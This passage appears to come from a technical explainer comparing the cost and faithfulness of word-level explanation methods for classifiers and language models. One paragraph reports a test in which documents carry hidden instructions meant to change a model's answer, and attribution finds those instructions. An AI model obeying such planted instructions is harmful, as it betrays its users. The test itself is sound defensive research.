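|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 30,600 | 306 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 375 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Never | – |

With 20 training runs instead of one, these break-even points are 20 times as high. Using 1,000 copies for LIME also favours LIME, raising the break-even point in the first row to about 1,500. The calculation leaves out the cost of labels, engineers' time and any loss of accuracy. These all count against the rationale model unless the owner was going to train a classifier anyway.

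LIME's cost is easiest to justify for an audit, because a few explanations can expose a serious fault. The workers who chose between Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifiers saw explanations of only six messages. Ten explanations of 200-token texts would cost $80 with GPT-6.2 Astra, without discounts. The cost may also be reasonable for a single important decision, such as a disputed loan refusal that a person would otherwise spend an hour reviewing, although paying more doesn't make the word weights easier to interpret.

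Asking the model to explain itself takes far less computation, but the answer may be wrong. AlMarri and colleagues asked four models whether each column of a table would push the prediction up, push it down or have no effect, then compared the answers with the models' Shapley values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%. Some disagreement was likely even for a model that could describe its own behaviour accurately, because the models answered about each column in general rather than for a particular case, and the Shapley values were estimates.

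Explaining every prediction with LIME is too expensive for a busy service. At $8 per million tokens, classifying a million 200-token posts a day costs $1,600. Explaining all of them would cost $8 million a day, and explaining one in 5,000 would add another $1,600 to the daily bill.

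## Ways to make word-level explanations cheaper

Some methods need less computation than LIME because they score fewer parts of the text or fit the surrogate model to fewer altered copies of it. Others run the copies through a smaller model or make no copies. Researchers tested many of these methods on question answering and summarisation, where the explanation shows which parts of a document led to an answer. The methods also work for classification, with the class label as the answer.

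### Scoring sentences before words

LIME needs several copies for every unit it scores, so one way to save is to score fewer units. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, score whole sentences first and look inside only the important ones. Their method, MExGen, has five steps:

1. Cut the text into sentences.
2. Delete a few sentences at a time, run the model on each copy and score every sentence.
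3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
4. Take the few highest-scoring sentences, provided they exceed a threshold, and split them into phrases or words.
5. Score the new mixture of words and whole sentences in the same way.

MExGen scores units with leave-one-out, a variant of Shapley values or C-LIME, a version of LIME that makes only five or ten copies per unit. For an article with 30 sentences of 20 words each, scoring all 600 words at ten copies per unit takes 6,000 copies. Scoring the sentences takes 300. If MExGen then splits two of them into words, it has 28 sentences and 40 words left to score, which takes another 680 copies. This brings the total to 980, about a sixth of the original number.

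To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the top-scoring parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the model's output moved from its original answer. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, a method for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, even though PartitionSHAP had at least as many model calls. C-LIME also clearly beat an ordinary version of LIME in the one setting where they could run both with the same units and number of calls. This shows that C-LIME makes better use of a small number of calls, but not that it matches LIME with 5,000 copies. Leave-one-out, which needs only one copy per unit, usually did almost as well as C-LIME.

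The first pass can miss important words. Suppose a long review contains the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". Deleting the whole sentence removes evidence for both verdicts, so the probability may hardly change. MExGen would then leave the sentence whole and never score "thin" or "superb". The rescaling also gives −1 to the sentence that counts most strongly against the answer, so MExGen won't split it either unless the user selects it.

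C-LIME can also miss evidence that a text repeats, as leave-one-out did in Delaunay's tests, because it deletes only a few units at once.

### Fitting a sparse model to a few dozen copies

An ordinary linear fit needs more copies than units. Otherwise, infinitely many sets of weights match the model's outputs perfectly. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) assumes that only a few sentences matter, so it fits the surrogate with the lasso, which sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 copies were enough to explain an answer based on 98 sentences.

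For each copy of the text, ContextCite keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability. It then computes the probability that the model would still give its original answer, and fits the surrogate to the log-odds of that answer. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every copy the same weight, so its scores describe the model's behaviour on texts with about half their sentences missing.

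The number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to

k × log d

where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 980 multiplies log d by only 1.5. But going from 3 relevant sentences to 30 multiplies the number of copies by ten.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task with two small language models. With 32 copies, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients, and more copies improved it further. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few copies.

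Another test of ContextCite used documents containing a hidden instruction meant to change the model's answer, so when an attack succeeded, the text responsible was known. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In two much smaller tests on another model, it did so 90% and 85% of the time.

On a reading comprehension task, ContextCite's surrogate predicted the effect of random deletions less well for words than for sentences, though ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods at scoring words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both are likely in a film review, where dozens of words can express the verdict. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies the same sparse fit to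 single tokens, on the grounds that a language model often relies on only a few parts of its input.

Users can check whether the assumption holds for their own text by leaving a few copies out of the fit and seeing how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on them. The fit is likely to fail if several sentences contain the same information.

At $8 per million tokens, ContextCite's 32 copies of a 1,000-token text cost about $0.26, compared with $40 for LIME's 5,000. However, ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many commercial models don't return. LIME-LLM uses only 20 copies but needs a language model to write them.

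### Finding interactions with fewer copies

Like LIME's surrogate, a sparse linear model misses interactions between words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. Here is an extreme version with invented scores, where positive numbers mean a favourable verdict:

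| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 2 |
| Her acting fails to impress | −2 |
| Her acting never to impress | −2 |
| Her acting to impress | 2 |

The average score is zero whether or not "never" is present, and the same is true for "fails", so a linear fit would give both words a weight of zero.

SPEX instead writes the score as a sum with one term for every group of words T:

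score = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^(number of words in T that are present)

In the example, F is 2 for the pair "never" and "fails" and zero for every other group. The pair's term is +2 when both words are present or both are absent, and −2 when only one is present. These values reproduce the table exactly.

A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five words, so SPEX can't test them all. It assumes that few groups matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important group then produces its own pattern of sign changes in the outputs, and a decoding algorithm uses that pattern to identify the group. On long texts, SPEX predicted the outputs of language models up to 20% better than single-word methods.

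That takes far fewer forward passes than testing every group, but SPEX still needs about 20,000 for 100 words, four times LIME's default. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, the smaller groups within it usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random copies, then extracts the important groups from them.

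The number of copies still grows with the length of the text. Butler and colleagues tested between two and eight times n log₂ n copies for n words, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 copies for 100 words and 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. Explaining a long review can therefore take more computation than it does with LIME, but the resulting surrogate follows the model more closely. In their tests, adding copies eventually stopped improving a linear surrogate but continued to improve ProxySPEX.

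The sentiment test used only 20 film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In a simulation, ProxySPEX also did worse when a group of words mattered but the smaller groups within it didn't. The extreme version of "never fails" is such a case. A decision tree tests one word at a time, and neither word seems useful until the tree has tested the other. The results are harder to read than word weights, since matching the full fit took about 200 terms.

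### Explaining a smaller model instead

The copies can also go to a cheaper model. Liu, Yu and Zhang ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on 12 language models, with 1,000 copies per explanation, and tested whether an explanation computed on one model also fits another. For classification, they measured how often the surrogate fitted to the small model predicted the large model's answers on altered copies. The table shows LIME's results for GPT-4o, as a percentage of the score that GPT-4o's own explanations achieved:

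| Small model | Sentiment | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions where both models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | – | 64% | 83% |

Generating an explanation with the 1.5-billion-parameter model requires only a consumer graphics card. The last column comes from using the small model's explanation only when both models give the same answer to the original question. This check requires one call to the large model.

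The method assumes that models with similar answers have similar reasons, but the check shows that this is only partly true. The check raised the smallest model from 64% to 83%, so agreement on the answer is informative, but a gap remained even on questions where the answers matched. The check made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The scores may also make the two models' reasons look more alike than they are. A surrogate is scored only on whether it predicts the large model's label on an altered text, not on which words it uses. Suppose GPT-4o relied on "but" to classify a review as positive, while the small model relied on "superb". In altered copies that contain both words or neither, the small model's surrogate would often still predict GPT-4o's label.

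Differences between a small model and the large model it stands in for matter most in an audit, because explanations of the small model can't show a fault that only the large model has. A model trained on other data, for example, would probably not have relied on "Posting" as the newsgroup classifier did, so its explanations would not have shown that fault.

Liu and colleagues also report two puzzling results. When they explained short written answers, the smallest Qwen model's explanation scored 12.5% better on a deletion test for GPT-4o than GPT-4o's own explanation. Kernel SHAP explanations computed on DeepSeek-V3 predicted that model's behaviour worse than explanations from some other models did, and DeepSeek-V3's probabilities fluctuated sharply between similar copies of the input text. A small model with smoother outputs can therefore give a better estimate than a noisy large one, but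 the first result may also mean that the deletion test does not distinguish well between models.

In a practical test, they also used a 7-billion-parameter model's explanations to choose which solved examples to remove from prompts for DeepSeek-V3. They could remove 83% to 96% as many examples as with DeepSeek-V3's own explanations before accuracy fell by a tenth. Choosing examples at random let them remove 59% to 84% as many, so the small model's explanations helped, but a good part of the reduction required no explanations.

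### Scoring the large model's answer with a small one

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) instead has the large model answer the original prompt once. The small model then computes how probable that answer is for each altered prompt, and a weighted linear fit turns the changes in probability into scores. This method doesn't require the small model to produce the same answer or the large model to return probabilities.

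They compared this with gSMILE, from *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), which reruns the large model on every altered prompt and measures how much its output changes. On 50 questions, with 60 altered copies of each, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed better with hand-marked words (F1 of 0.508) than gSMILE's scores for GPT-4o mini did (F1 of 0.368).

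The comparison measures plausibility, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o mini used these words. The agreement was modest, with a ROC-AUC of 0.563, compared with 0.5 for random scores. RoPE-LIME also discards the signs of its weights, so it can't show that a word counted against the answer.

Picov and Goru also developed a sampling scheme for longer inputs. On questions with 9 to 11 sentences of context, it reached an F1 of 0.455 against the sentences annotators had marked, compared with 0.272 for leave-one-out. They used the test questions to choose the best of several settings, which may account for some of the difference.

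*AttriBoT* (2024) combines several ways to speed up leave-one-out. It can reuse the stored computation for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work on average when only one sentence is missing, but little with LIME's random deletions. It can also score groups of sentences before single ones, much as MExGen does, or use a small model in place of the large one.

Pruning uses a small model to find and remove the parts of the text that matter least, so the large model scores only what is left. If pruning keeps 10 of 100 equally long sentences, leave-one-out takes 11 passes over a text a tenth as long, which is about as much computation as one pass over the full text. Without pruning, it would take 101 full passes. However, if the small model removes a sentence that matters, the large model can't score it. In AttriBoT's tests, smaller models gave scores that were less faithful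 to those of the large model.

### Training a network to predict LIME's scores

Once set up, PLEX explains a sentence in one pass through the classifier, without altered copies. To set it up, Rahulamathavan and colleagues run LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per class, then train a small network to predict the resulting scores from the classifier's internal vectors. For a new sentence, the network transforms BERT's vector for each word and its vector for the special token used in classification. A word's score is the cosine similarity between its transformed vector and the special token's.

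PLEX took 0.52 seconds to explain a short sentence, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 copies. When LIME supplied the scores, preparation took about seven hours per task, one to collect the scores and six for training. PLEX saves 5.15 seconds per sentence, so the time saved equals the preparation time after about 4,900 explanations. Fewer explanations would be needed if LIME used its default of 5,000 copies.

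The paper's abstract reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but agreement on the most important words is lower. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME ranked the same word first nearly 80% of the time. Their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by about 50%. The overlap rises again for longer lists because both lists eventually contain the whole sentence. The signs of the scores agreed much more often, matching for 98% of words with a score of at least 0.05 in absolute value in a comparison with SHAP on another task.

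Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva measured the effect of the disagreements in *PFLex*, a workshop paper on a closely related method, by removing the single most important word from each sentence. The emotion classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 19.8% when LIME chose the word and to 34.2% when their network did. The network finds influential words but misses some that LIME finds.

Part of the problem may lie in how PLEX weights its training errors. The loss for a word is proportional to

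|LIME's score| × |PLEX's score − LIME's score|

If LIME gives "superb" a score of 0.8 and PLEX gives it 0.5, the loss is 0.24. If LIME gives "the" a score of zero, the loss is zero whatever PLEX predicts. Training therefore does not directly penalize PLEX for highlighting words that LIME scores as irrelevant.

PLEX also learns LIME's mistakes. If LIME gives "good" a positive weight in "not good film", the network learns to do the same, and the *PFLex* paper acknowledges that training on LIME's scores may pass on its biases. Each new classifier needs its own network, and training one requires access to the classifier's internal vectors, which most commercial models don't provide. The PLEX tests used only BERT and its variants, so it is unclear how well it works on a prompted language model.

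### Asking the model which words mattered

A language model can also be asked, in one extra query, to quote the words that led to its answer. For a 1,000-token text on GPT-6.2 Astra, this costs about one cent if the model does no additional reasoning: $0.008 for the input and $0.002 for a 50-token list of words. But the quoted words may seem plausible even if the model did not rely on them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles. They numbered the parts of each article and asked the model that had written the summary to rank them by importance. They then deleted the top-ranked parts, as in their other tests. Higher numbers mean that deleting those parts changed the result more:

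| Model and measure | Articles | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, probability of the summary | XSUM | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.3, probability of the summary | CNN/Daily Mail | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3, change in the text | XSUM | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Granite 3.3, change in the text | CNN/Daily Mail | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, change in the text | XSUM | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
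| DeepSeek-V3, change in the text | CNN/Daily Mail | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The models' own rankings never beat the deletion methods, but DeepSeek-V3 tied with leave-one-out on one dataset. The gaps were smaller for DeepSeek-V3 than for Granite 3.3, which has only 8 billion parameters. This suggests that stronger models may rank their evidence better. The test favours C-LIME and leave-one-out because they choose the important parts using the same measure that the test uses to score them. The test also ranks sentences and phrases, whereas a classifier's decision may depend on one word.

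Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), who found that models' own explanations identified keywords for question answering less faithfully than numerical scores did. AlMarri and colleagues also found that models' explanations agreed poorly with Shapley values. All these tests used models much weaker than current ones, so they give reason to check a model's quotes but don't prove that current models get them wrong.

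Checking a quote takes three more passes through the model. One removes the quoted words to measure comprehensiveness, one keeps only those words to measure sufficiency, and one removes the same number of random words as a baseline. The quote is suspect if removing its words changes the probability no more than removing random ones. If the change is much larger, the quoted words probably did matter, although the model may have left out others that mattered as much.

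### Access, passes and losses compared

The savings can multiply, since a user can score sentences first, fit a sparse model and run the copies on a small model. So can the errors. The table gives the number of passes for each method on its own:

| Method | Access needed | Passes per explanation | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | Outputs | 5,000 | Random error, no interactions |
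| MExGen | Outputs, even plain text | 1 to 10 per unit scored | Misses words in low-scoring sentences |
| ContextCite | Probability of the answer | From 32 | Less accurate for words than for sentences |
| SPEX | Class scores | About 20,000 for 100 words | Costs more than LIME |
| ProxySPEX | Class scores | About 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words | Misses some interactions, hard to read |
| LIME on a small model | Large model's answer | 1,000 on the small model, 1 on the large | The two models' reasons may differ |
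| RoPE-LIME | Large model's answer | 60 on the small model, 1 on the large | Same, and no signs |
| AttriBoT | Probability of the answer, control of the computation for caching | At most 1 per unit, plus 1 | Less faithful with smaller models |
| PLEX | Internal vectors | 1, after about seven hours of preparation | Copies LIME's errors and adds its own |
| Model quotes its evidence | Text output | 1 extra answer | Words may not be the ones it used |
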